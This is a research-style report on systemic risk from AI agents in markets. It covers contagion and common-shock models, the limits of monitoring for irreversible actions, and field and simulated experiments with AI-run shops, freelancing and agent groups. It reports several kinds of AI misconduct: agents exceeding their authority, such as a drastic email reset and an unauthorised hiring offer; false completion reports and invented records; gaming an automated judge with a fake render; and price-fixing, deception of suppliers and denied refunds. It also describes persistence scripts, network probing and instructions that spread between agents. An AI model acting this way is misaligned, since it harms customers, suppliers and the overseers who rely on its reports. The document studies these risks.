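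Adding a second model reduces the loss from each shock but not the expected shortfall. If half of the agents move to a second model with its own 0.5 per cent chance of failure, each shock hits only half of the agents, but shocks come twice as often. The average loss in a shock month falls from 101 to 51, and shock months now make up all of the worst 1 per cent of months, so the expected shortfall is still 51. With ten models, it falls to about 12. These figures assume that the models fail independently, but they may not if their developers trained them on the same data.

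### Faults that pass from agent to agent

Contagion can travel through the messages that agents exchange, the tools they share, or logins that work on several systems. Nagaraj and Lee take the mathematics from the study of epidemics. The branching ratio, β, is the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects:

β = contacts per agent × chance of transmission per contact

With 10 contacts and an 8 per cent chance of transmission, β is 0.8. One affected agent affects 0.8 others on average, these affect 0.64 more, and so on. The whole series adds up to 5 agents, whether the market has a thousand agents or a million. With a 20 per cent chance, β is 2, and the number of newly affected agents doubles at each step until the fault starts to run into agents it has already reached. The share S of all agents that a large outbreak affects in the end is the solution of

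S = 1 − e^(−βS)

An agent escapes a fault if it has no affected contacts that would pass the fault on. If S is the share of agents affected, an agent has βS such contacts on average, and in a random network the chance of having none is e^(−βS). This chance must equal the share of agents that escape, 1 − S. For β = 2, S is about 80 per cent. When β is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0, so no large outbreak occurs. Even at β = 2, a fault that starts in one agent has about a 20 per cent chance of dying out early.

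If the market is divided into ten sealed segments of equal size, an outbreak that starts in one segment can still affect 80 per cent of the agents there, but only 8 per cent of the whole market. This limit applies when the fault has a single origin. An attacker who starts an outbreak in every segment can still affect 80 per cent of the whole market.

The seals also have to stop persuasion. An agent under an attacker's control may send another agent a request that looks authorised, and the second agent then carries it out with its own legitimate permissions. Nagaraj and Lee add the effect of persuasion to that of shared tools and logins. If shared tools and logins contribute 0.8 to the branching ratio, β, and persuasion contributes 0.4, β is 1.2 and a large outbreak affects 31 per cent of agents. A firm that audits only its tools and logins would measure 0.8 and wrongly conclude that it is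 safe.

The two numbers can be added only if an agent that has been persuaded to take a harmful action then spreads the fault by both routes. If it can pass on only the request, a large outbreak requires one route's number to exceed 1 by itself, and neither does here. Nagaraj and Lee recommend using the sum as the cautious figure. Experiments on groups of agents have begun to measure how often one agent passes an error to another.

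A bigger weakness is the assumption of a random network, in which any two agents are equally likely to be in contact. Real markets have hubs. Suppose 90 per cent of agents have 5 contacts each and the other 10 per cent, which work for large marketplaces, have 55. The average is still 10. But because hubs have so many links, a fault travelling along a link reaches a hub 55 per cent of the time and can then spread to 54 other agents. On average, a newly reached agent has 31.5 further contacts. At a transmission chance of 8 per cent, β is therefore about 2.5 rather than 0.8, and a market that looked safe can have a large outbreak. Nagaraj and Lee accept that the exact threshold depends on the shape of the network, but expect some threshold to exist in any case.

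Whether more contacts make a fault spread more easily depends on how agents communicate. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, compare two assumptions. If every link carries a fixed amount of exposure, doubling an agent's contacts doubles its branching ratio. If each agent instead sends a fixed number of messages, doubling its contacts halves the messages each contact receives, and the branching ratio stays the same. A purchasing agent that sends its full order history to every supplier fits the first assumption, and one limited to 20 messages a day fits the second.

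Niu and colleagues also simulated networks of 32 agents and found that the threshold was not sharp. They counted a run as an outbreak if a false claim took hold in at least seven agents. In one set of runs, outbreaks occurred 4.6 per cent of the time at a branching ratio of 0.64 and 19.6 per cent of the time at 1.2. For a small firm with a few dozen agents, an outbreak is therefore still possible at a ratio just below 1 and not certain just above it.

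Cutting links also removes a way for agents to correct one another. If each agent is right 65 per cent of the time and takes a majority vote among itself and its neighbours, it needs 16 neighbours to be right 90 per cent of the time. Under Niu and colleagues' assumptions, no network of 32 agents can reach that accuracy and keep the branching ratio below 1 if agents accept false claims too readily. This calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, in which case the extra links add to the risk of contagion without improving accuracy.

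### Agents that react to one another

Agents can make each other's losses worse without passing on any fault. When other buyers' agents stock up on oak, the furniture maker's agent may sensibly buy more as well, which gives the others a further reason to buy. Nagaraj and Lee describe this with a number λ, between 0 and 1, for how much of the other agents' average loss each agent adds to its own. The average loss then becomes

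(common shock + ordinary loss) / (1 − λ)

If λ is 0.5, an extra loss of 1 leads to a further 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of 2. This doubles the earlier expected shortfall from 51 to 102 and the expected loss from 1.5 to 3.

In this model, as long as λ stays constant, interaction between agents amplifies systemic risk from other sources but doesn't create it. Without the common shock, interaction raises the ordinary loss from 1 to 2, and in a large population the loss is 2 every month. The firms pay more, but they can budget for it because no month is worse than the others.

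The result changes if agents copy each other more under stress. Suppose λ is 0.1 in normal months and rises to 0.6 in the 0.5 per cent of months when the market is in disorder. The average loss is then 1.11 in a normal month and 2.5 in a disorderly one. In the worst 1 per cent of months it averages 1.8, compared with 1.12 across all months. The agents in this example share no models, tools or data sources. Their losses rise together only because they all copy more at the same time, so running different models would not help.

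Nagaraj and Lee call the rise of λ under stress a conjecture and know of no experiment that has tested it. They cite a 2025 study by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed the crowd less than finance professionals had, though instructions to maximise profit changed this somewhat. With the numbers above, the effect is also small, adding about 0.7 to the loss in the worst months, whereas the shared fault added almost 50. It would become serious only if λ were close to 1.

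### Harm that nobody can undo

A bank holds capital so that money from elsewhere can make good a loss. No reserve can recover a stolen customer database or a deleted archive that had no backup. Nagaraj and Lee therefore treat irreversible actions separately. If agents take such actions only during a common shock, the expected shortfall per agent is

θ × φ × g × (1 − c) × p / t

Here θ is the loss from one irreversible action, φ is the chance that an exposed agent takes it during a shock, g is the share of agents that are exposed, and c is the strength of prevention, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). As before, p is the probability of the shock and t is the fraction of cases counted as the worst.

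If an irreversible transfer costs $100,000, every agent is exposed, and each has a 50 per cent chance of making the transfer in a shock, the result is $25,000 per agent when p is 0.5 per cent and t is 1 per cent. Making 80 per cent of such transfers technically impossible reduces this to $5,000, as does allowing only a fifth of the agents to make them. Because detection does not appear in the formula, Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot lower this part of the risk.

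That conclusion depends heavily on Nagaraj and Lee's axiom that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. They also count a human sign-off before the action as prevention. Under these definitions, the result is close to a truism, because a check that comes too late to stop an irreversible action does no good. They acknowledge that if review can block a share q of these actions, the remaining risk falls to 1 − q of its former size.

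For a single agent with a limit of $2,500 on its expected shortfall, they calculate that irreversible losses alone come to about $148,000, and conclude that detection can never meet the limit. But if review can act in time, it would meet the limit by stopping a little over 98 per cent of the actions that cause these losses, which is demanding but far from impossible.

Nagaraj and Lee have a better argument for prevention, which doesn't depend on the axiom. In one of their simulations, reviewers who examine a harmful action stop it before it takes effect nine times in ten. But they can't examine everything when many alarms arrive at once, and about 0.066 per cent of sessions still end in an irreversible catastrophe. A firm running a thousand sessions a year might go a year without one, but at a million sessions there would be about 660. Review that seems excellent in a pilot can therefore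 be inadequate for the finished product, and the firm would do better to remove the agent's ability to make the largest transfers.

Restricting a dangerous permission to a few agents works only if they can't draw others in. Suppose 1 per cent of agents are exposed, and each can expose others, for instance by convincing them that a certain kind of transfer is approved. With a branching ratio of 0.8, the exposed share grows to about 4.5 per cent. With a ratio of 2, it grows to about 80 per cent, so the restriction achieves almost nothing.

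### Numbers that nobody has measured

The probability of a common shock matters more than almost anything else in these formulas, and it is the hardest number to estimate. In the earlier example, a monthly probability of 0.1 per cent gives an expected shortfall of 11, and a probability of 1 per cent gives 101. Three years of records could not settle which is right, because the chance of seeing no shock in that time is 96 per cent at the lower probability and still 70 per cent at the higher one. Nagaraj and Lee call estimating this probability the main open problem, and suggest trying a range of assumed values instead of relying on a single estimate. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for methods that past records don't contain.

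If a shock did happen, its cause would not be obvious either. If a thousand purchasing agents overpay on the same afternoon, the cause may be a bad model update, a fault that passed between them, or agents copying each other's bids. The total loss looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Using a second foundation model might help against a bad update but would do little about copying. Nagaraj and Lee point out that more data on totals would not separate the causes. To do that, an investigator would need to change something deliberately, such as which agents can send messages to which.

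In *Contagion in financial networks*, a Bank of England working paper, Gai and Kapadia (2010) modelled how defaults spread and found that financial systems tend to be "robust-yet-fragile", meaning that contagion is unlikely but can be extremely widespread when it occurs. They used this to explain why the financial system's ability to withstand fairly large shocks before 2007 was a poor guide to what came next.

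### Why debts and faults spread differently

More links between banks can make a widespread failure less likely, according to *Contagion in Financial Networks*, an early draft of Gai and Kapadia's paper. In Nagaraj and Lee's contagion model, adding links always makes an outbreak more likely if each link's chance of transmission stays the same. Both can be right because different things travel along the links in the two models.

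When a bank fails to repay a debt, its creditors divide the loss. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved that the effect of dividing losses depends on the size of the shock. For small shocks, the safest network is one in which every bank owes equal amounts to all the others, and the most fragile is a ring, in which each bank owes everything to one other bank. When shocks exceed a certain size, the fully connected network becomes fragile, and banks do better in groups that have few claims on each other.

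In a simplified example, eleven firms each hold a reserve of 15, and one of them fails to repay its debts. It owes money either to all ten others or only to two partners, which have no debts outside the group.

| Unpaid debt | Owed equally to ten firms | Owed equally to two partners |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Each loses 10 and none fails | Each loses 50 and both fail |
| 300 | Each loses 30 and all ten fail | Each loses 150 and both fail |

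With the smaller debt, spreading the loss saves every firm, but with the larger debt it ruins firms that would otherwise have been unaffected. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, weak links between groups shift more of the loss to outside creditors of the failed banks, such as depositors.

When an agent sends a planted instruction to ten others, each receives the whole instruction, so it does not weaken as it spreads. A loss, by contrast, can become harmless when it is shared, as in the top left cell of the table. The case for dense links therefore applies to agents that owe each other money, but not to agents that pass on faulty data or instructions. Acemoglu and colleagues note a similar limit to their own result. In networks of suppliers whose effects on one another are roughly proportional, the risk of a large downturn depends on how unevenly the firms are connected, not on how dense the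 links are.

Purchasing agents can be in both situations at once. If a fault leads the furniture maker's agent to order timber that the firm can't pay for, its suppliers share the loss, so having many of them helps. But if the agent also sends them a false forecast of demand, having many suppliers makes things worse. A model with only one kind of link would miss one of these effects.

### An electricity grid

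*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) looks for similar dangers outside finance. One of its two scenarios is a smart grid, an electricity network in which AI agents trade and help to run the system. The paper describes four patterns that could arise: trading agents that follow each other and make prices swing, agents that keep prices high without an explicit agreement, chaotic markets where different kinds of agents meet, and agents that develop their own forms of communication. The paper's method, constructing plausible scenarios, can reveal dangers that nobody had listed, but it can't show how likely they are.

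A power grid might serve 100,000 households whose AI agents each decide when to charge a 5-kilowatt battery. If one battery in ten is charging at any moment and the agents decide independently, they draw about 50 megawatts, and the total rarely varies from that by more than 1.5 megawatts. If they all rely on the same price forecast, and it shows that electricity will be cheapest at two in the morning, they all charge then and draw 500 megawatts. This is a common shock, even though no agent has malfunctioned and the forecast may have been correct when it was issued. If the agents then all stop charging because the price has jumped, they are also reacting to one another, and demand falls as quickly as it rose.

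Other parts of the scenario fit the formulas less well. Agents that keep electricity prices high cause a steady loss to every customer without any fault or outbreak. This raises the expected loss and the expected shortfall by the same amount, so the gap between them, which reveals a common shock, does not change. Variety among agents protects against a shared fault, but it may not make prices stable if markets can become chaotic when different kinds of agents interact.

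### Speed and tight coupling

A grid has to balance supply and demand continuously, so there is little time to correct a mistake. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their formulas for populations of agents mostly leave out time, and a later chapter of their paper develops a continuous-time version. The sociologist Charles Perrow made time a major part of his account in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

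Perrow classified systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its operators can understand what is going wrong. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants, even if everyone is competent. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the light indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close.

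His account is qualitative, so it gives no probability to compare with the figures above, and people can disagree about how complex or tightly coupled a given system is. It is useful for AI agents because it focuses on features of a system that a firm can change. For example, a firm can loosen the coupling without changing the model by making its agent wait an hour before large payments. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) likewise argues that the effect of agents on the financial system depends on how people build, connect and govern them, not only on how intelligent the models are.

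Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge. Complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise when something unexpected happens, but tightly coupled systems need central control and fixed responses because nobody has time to improvise. Faster agents make this conflict worse. If the battery agents react to each other once a second and λ is 0.5, a disturbance eventually doubles, and almost all of that growth happens in the first ten seconds, so an engineer who takes a minute to understand the problem can only deal with its consequences.

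## Experiments that gave single agents money, accounts and a job to run

Nagaraj and Lee's formula for a single agent starts from the probability of a harmful action, which nobody has measured for a business like the furniture maker's. But since 2025, researchers have put individual agents in charge of shops, a café, freelance projects and email accounts, and recorded what went wrong. Some were failures of competence, such as selling stock below cost. Others were failures of conduct, in which an agent deceived someone or exceeded its authority, sometimes while doing its job very well.

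### An office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that an agent using Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent had a starting balance and instructions to make a profit. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler, so people handled every order.

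The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. When employees began asking for tungsten cubes, it bought a large number and priced them below cost. It also offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who were about 99 per cent of its customers. On an item that costs $80 and sells for $100, that discount would turn a $20 profit into a $5 loss. When an employee pointed out the problem, the agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

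The agent also made things up. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It cited a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and then told customers it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Its notes later recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this episode. The invented meeting is the most worrying part for an owner who reviews an agent's work afterwards, because the false entry was in the agent's own records.

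A second phase, covered in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and added machines in New York and London. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, track customers, and collect payment before ordering. It still couldn't pay suppliers, because Anthropic wanted a person to check every purchase. Weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. But models, tools and instructions all changed during this phase, and employees grew tired of haggling, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from better models.

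Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive, to make the shopkeeper more disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the executive approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. Both agents used the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. A firm that replaces its human reviewer with a copy of the agent's model could expect similar results.

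Neither agent reliably identified what it was allowed to do. An employee asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The chief executive proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with any difference from the January price settled in cash. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire and the pay was below California's minimum wage. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked the agent into giving away its entire stock when Anthropic let them test the system, and it went bankrupt.

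### A shop and a café open to the public

By the summer of 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In April 2026 it opened two larger businesses: Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by the agent Luna, and a café in Stockholm. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes the shop in detail, and *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) covers the café.

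| | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Google's Gemini |
| Starting money | $100,000 | About $21,000 |
| Instructions | Open a shop and make a profit | Run a profitable, friendly café |
| The agent's work | Stock, prices, opening hours, hiring | Permits, suppliers, stock, hiring |
| People's work | Staffing the shop and reviewing dismissals | Making and serving the coffee |
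| Early result | Sales but no profit after four months | $5,700 in sales and three quarters of the budget gone after one month |

The café's agent set up the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It was much worse at routine ordering. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that weren't needed for any dish on the menu. It sometimes ordered too much bread, and sometimes ordered it so late that the baristas had to stop selling sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the cause was the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Once an order had dropped out of that window, the agent had no memory of placing it.

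Luna had a similar problem in San Francisco. It wrote an attendance policy and lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged training for months but took no contractual action. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and reconsider. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Failures like these are hard to find in a short test, because an agent that places one order or applies one policy has little to keep track of.

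Both businesses continued to struggle. Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that Andon Market was still losing money in September, though its staff were satisfied. Much of the café's early spending went on one-time costs (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental*, 2026), so its first month was a poor guide to its prospects. But Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that in November it still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue. On those days the café failed Qu and colleagues' break-even condition on the cost of the model alone, before paying for coffee, rent or wages.

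Those accounts leave out how the café's mistakes affected other people. When its agent made ordering errors, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order, and the police had to return one of its applications for revision. Willison (2026) argues that it is unethical to take up outsiders' time like this, and that a person should approve any action that affects them. His objection applies even if the business is profitable. A supplier may spend an hour correcting an agent's order without the agent's owner ever noticing, which is similar to the harm to the rival firm in the review game.

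### Freelance work

Freelancing is a more plausible income for a self-funding agent than running a café, because selling digital work requires no premises or stock. The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, measures whether agents can do such work well enough. It contains 240 real projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, Scale AI reports. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good as the professional's.

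United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reports that in the first results, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of projects acceptably, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 2.1 per cent and GPT-5 at 1.7 per cent. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 6.3 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best result therefore rose from about 6 acceptable projects to about 38. The newer agents also had more help. Each had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its drafts.

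These rates allow a rough estimate of whether an agent could cover its costs by freelancing. The projects are worth $583 on average. If the projects an agent completes successfully are typical, it would earn about $15 per attempt at the original rate of 2.5 per cent and $92 at 15.8 per cent. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. An agent that always spent the full amount would lose about $58 per attempt, but one that kept its average cost below $92 would make a profit. It could do much better by accepting only projects it would complete well, but it would need to judge its own work accurately, and the Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about theirs.

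The estimate also assumes clients keep arriving with clear instructions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that tests like this one use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so even a high score wouldn't mean an agent could do a whole job. A freelancer also has to find clients, agree on a price and deal with clients who change their minds.

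When a client asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't show that model. This result concerned the agent's conduct as much as its skill. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see the difference, but an automated judge that can't operate the software reliably would miss it. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and adjusted it to match human ratings of earlier agents. This judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9 per cent, whereas human judges had found 6.25 per cent.

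### False reports and drastic actions

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make a group of six agents misbehave. All six ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to messaging services, files and scheduled tasks. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had no budget, but each had its own email account and a rented computer on which it could run any command and rewrite its own instructions. Each had an owner, who set it up and gave it most of its tasks.

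A researcher gave a fictional password to an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, and asked it to keep the secret. Ash then revealed that a secret existed, and the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. As the researcher kept pressing, Ash suggested resetting the email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. It asked for confirmation, received it, asked again, and then carried out the reset. Ash lost access to its email, and nobody had reliably checked whether the secret was gone.

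Requiring an agent to ask a person before taking a drastic action would not have prevented this, because Ash did ask someone, but that person had no authority over the account. The furniture maker's agent could make the same mistake if a supplier asked it to delete a disputed invoice and it asked the supplier to confirm.

In several of the eleven case studies, agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. Some said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. If the purchasing agent writes that it has cancelled an order for $5,000 of oak, the manager needs to see the supplier's confirmation.

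Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. They gave strangers direct access to the agents, against OpenClaw's security guidance, and encouraged them to cause trouble. The agents could schedule tasks for themselves but rarely did, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions. One agent, told to check email and reply when appropriate, answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop. Some unsafe practices also passed from one agent to another. Experiments on groups of interacting agents examine this danger more closely.

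### Profit and deception in simulated markets

Real shops are slow and expensive to run, so Andon Labs also tests models on simulated ones. In its Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of them hostile. The score is an average over five runs, each starting with $500. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ended with just over $8,000 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500, Futurism reported.

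Agents that earned high balances did not always behave well. In the Arena, a second version of the test, several agents run competing machines at the same location. Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there to fix prices. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that its successor, Opus 4.7, lied to suppliers and denied refunds but lost to GPT-5.5, which used "clean tactics". The article relied on a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, though Altman was citing Andon Labs' results.

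The next Claude model, Opus 4.8, behaved better and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that price-fixing was the only abuse from earlier models that it still showed, and that it did this less often. Andon Labs suspects that a memory problem reduced its earnings. At its highest setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7. This text filled its context window, so the software had to condense the agent's history more than twice as often and may have lost details each time. At a lower setting, Opus 4.8 reasoned less and earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7. Honesty might explain the remaining gap, but the test doesn't establish that.

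Deception returned with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how the model invented a cheaper offer to pressure a supplier, and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In the Arena, Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices. In another set of simulated businesses, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

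Claude Opus 5, released in July, also invented quotes from rival suppliers. It recognised that price-fixing could break American competition law but later proposed similar arrangements, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Its refunds in six Arena runs totalled $8.54.

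The number of broken truces is a poor measure of harm, because customers benefit when a price-fixing agreement collapses. TechFeed's report that Opus 5 ignored complaints that deserved a refund is stronger evidence against it. Opus 5 also broke an agreement with Kimi K3 and hid the breach from Kimi K3 for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi K3's prices.

### Why better agents may not behave better

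Greater competence has reduced the most obvious business failures. Anthropic's shop stopped losing money in most weeks, and the best automation rate for freelance work rose about sixfold in less than a year. The same evidence shows no steady improvement in conduct, which got better with Opus 4.8 and worse again with Fable 5.

Some kinds of misconduct require skill. The AI shopkeeper of early 2025 gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and an agent that can't keep to its own prices is unlikely to organise a cartel. A more capable agent can plan further ahead and work out what a supplier or competitor will believe. The vending tests also measure success only in money. An agent that refuses a justified $3 refund ends up with $3 more, unless the simulation makes that customer stay away.

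Training can change conduct, however. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. OpenAI changed several stages of training to achieve this, so the result is not evidence that conduct improves by itself as models become more capable. A lower rate doesn't guarantee less harm. If the rate of misconduct halves and a firm responds by giving the model three times as many tasks, the number of incidents rises by half. If the firm also stops checking because the agent has become more reliable, each incident may last longer.

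Measurements of conduct also depend heavily on the situation. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, and Andon Labs published its critical findings five days later. Both can be right, because Anthropic's audit covered a standard set of situations, while Andon Labs placed the model under pressure to make money against competitors for a simulated year. The Andon Labs test is closer to the job of a purchasing agent.

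### What close supervision and simulation hide

An agent may behave differently in a simulation if it treats the simulation as a game. People do this without becoming dishonest in real life, but Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that nobody has shown that AI models distinguish a test from real business as reliably as people distinguish a video game from reality. The simulated cartels are therefore a reason for concern about real markets, but they don't show how often agents would fix prices there.

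The real businesses avoid that problem, but people repeatedly stepped in, so the recorded losses are those that occurred under supervision. At Andon Market, someone reminded Luna of its policy, and at Anthropic's shop, someone stopped the onion contract. Without those interventions, the late employee might have stayed on indefinitely, and the contract would have gone ahead. To estimate the losses under minimal oversight, researchers would need to record each intervention and what the agent was about to do.

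The customers, Anthropic's own employees, also tried much harder than ordinary shoppers to trick the agent, so it may look worse than it would in a normal shop. But they did it for fun and could gain little more than a cheap tungsten cube. A professional fraudster who found a weakness in an agent with $50,000 to spend would exploit it until the money ran out.

Small trials can also miss rare disasters, as a pilot could in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation. If an agent makes a ruinous mistake once in 1,000 days on average, there is about a 66 per cent chance that no such mistake will occur in a trial of seven machines that each run for 60 days.

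## Experiments on groups of interacting agents

Researchers have mostly studied contagion and shared failures separately. They study contagion by planting a false claim, a strange idea or a half-finished piece of misconduct in one agent and counting how many others take it up. They study shared behaviour by keeping agents from communicating and measuring how often they act alike.

### Ideas that spread through a coding team

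In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can win others over to an idea and get them to pass it on. Six agents shared a coding project, with 30 turns each. Five started with ordinary instructions and could write code, run commands and send messages. The sixth was given an ideology and told to spread it, and could only send messages. The researchers had a language model rewrite the sixth agent's instructions over many rounds and kept the versions that spread best, so the results describe ideas selected for how well they spread, not typical ones.

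Two of the ideas, the protection of whales and the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The other two were the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI systems over people. Near the end, each agent learned that its working memory was about to be erased and had one turn to write notes for later. A language model graded the notes from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as infected only if its notes scored 3, meaning they openly argued for the idea. An agent that discussed whales at length but wrote notes only about the state of the code would not count. The measure can also miss agents that did adopt an idea. DeepSeek V3.2 showed no infection with AI welfare, apparently because it failed to write to its memory file.

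The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt it. The harmless ideas spread more widely. One team of Haiku agents began writing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because it had no email. Whoever was paying for that team would have lost the work it was supposed to do, so an idea that is harmless in itself can still be costly.

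Agents that adopted the idea of AI supremacy seldom did anything dangerous. In one of 20 trials with Gemini 3 Flash, agents probed the network they were running on. They more often wrote scripts to preserve the idea after a restart, and they commonly discussed isolating or converting agents that had not adopted it. Some of these discussions involved only agents that had started with ordinary instructions.

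### Why the second hop was hard

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried a layout in which the infected agent could message only one other agent, which could message the remaining four. Adoption was low because the idea usually got no further than that second agent. A likely reason is that the researchers had selected ideas by rewarding instructions that let one agent persuade five others directly, whatever those five did next. Unless the persuaded agents go on to persuade others, there is no outbreak, however many agents the first one reaches.

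A separate experiment followed ideas along a chain of agents. Two agents had a short exchange, after which they kept only their files. The agent that had just picked up the idea then met a new partner. When the researchers selected ideas that survived two such meetings, some lasted for ten. The content often changed along the way. A message about American dominance turned into one about the type of computer the agents ran on, and agents kept spreading it.

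Other messages in the chain instructed agents to take actions, from saving a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's files. Infected agents that stored such an instruction in the file defining their role, which their software loads at every start, passed it on in 55 per cent of their meetings. For those that stored it in an ordinary file, the rate was 17 per cent, mostly because they never mentioned it again. About nine in ten infected agents had used the role file, so the overall rate was about half. At that rate, the number of infected agents grows if each meets more than two uninfected agents.

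A one-paragraph warning in the role file about ideas that try to spread themselves cut transmission to almost nothing. It kept working when the researchers selected new messages to get past it, and many warned agents persuaded their infected partner to clean up its files. This result comes from the chains, not from the coding team. The warning also suits messages that ask the recipient to copy them, as all of these did, because a warned agent can recognise the request. A false report of an oak shortage contains no such request, and a purchasing agent would repeat it because buyers need to know.

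The results also varied by model. Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on even a message that the researchers had placed in its own role file. GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as easy to infect with these instructions as Haiku 4.5. A model's resistance to one harmful idea is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another. The infection rate fell when agents had a task to do, mostly because infected agents turned to the task and failed to spread the message. On a replica of a social network for agents, where the message had to compete with unrelated posts, the same selection method found no message that spread by persuasion alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the threat "real but currently limited", which seems fair for attackers whose methods are as basic as those in the study.

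### Taking over work that has already gone wrong

Two papers from 2024 had already shown infections of this kind in simulated agents. *Agent Smith* used a doctored image and *Prompt Infection* used text. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied a more ordinary route, in which one agent takes over another's unfinished job. Each of its 20 scenarios involved an office or technical task, such as handling refunds or releasing software, and an action the rules prohibited. Agents faced each scenario in three forms: as a legitimate task, as a direct request for the prohibited action, and as a job that an earlier agent had steered towards that action. A log the agents could not alter recorded whether they carried out the prohibited action.

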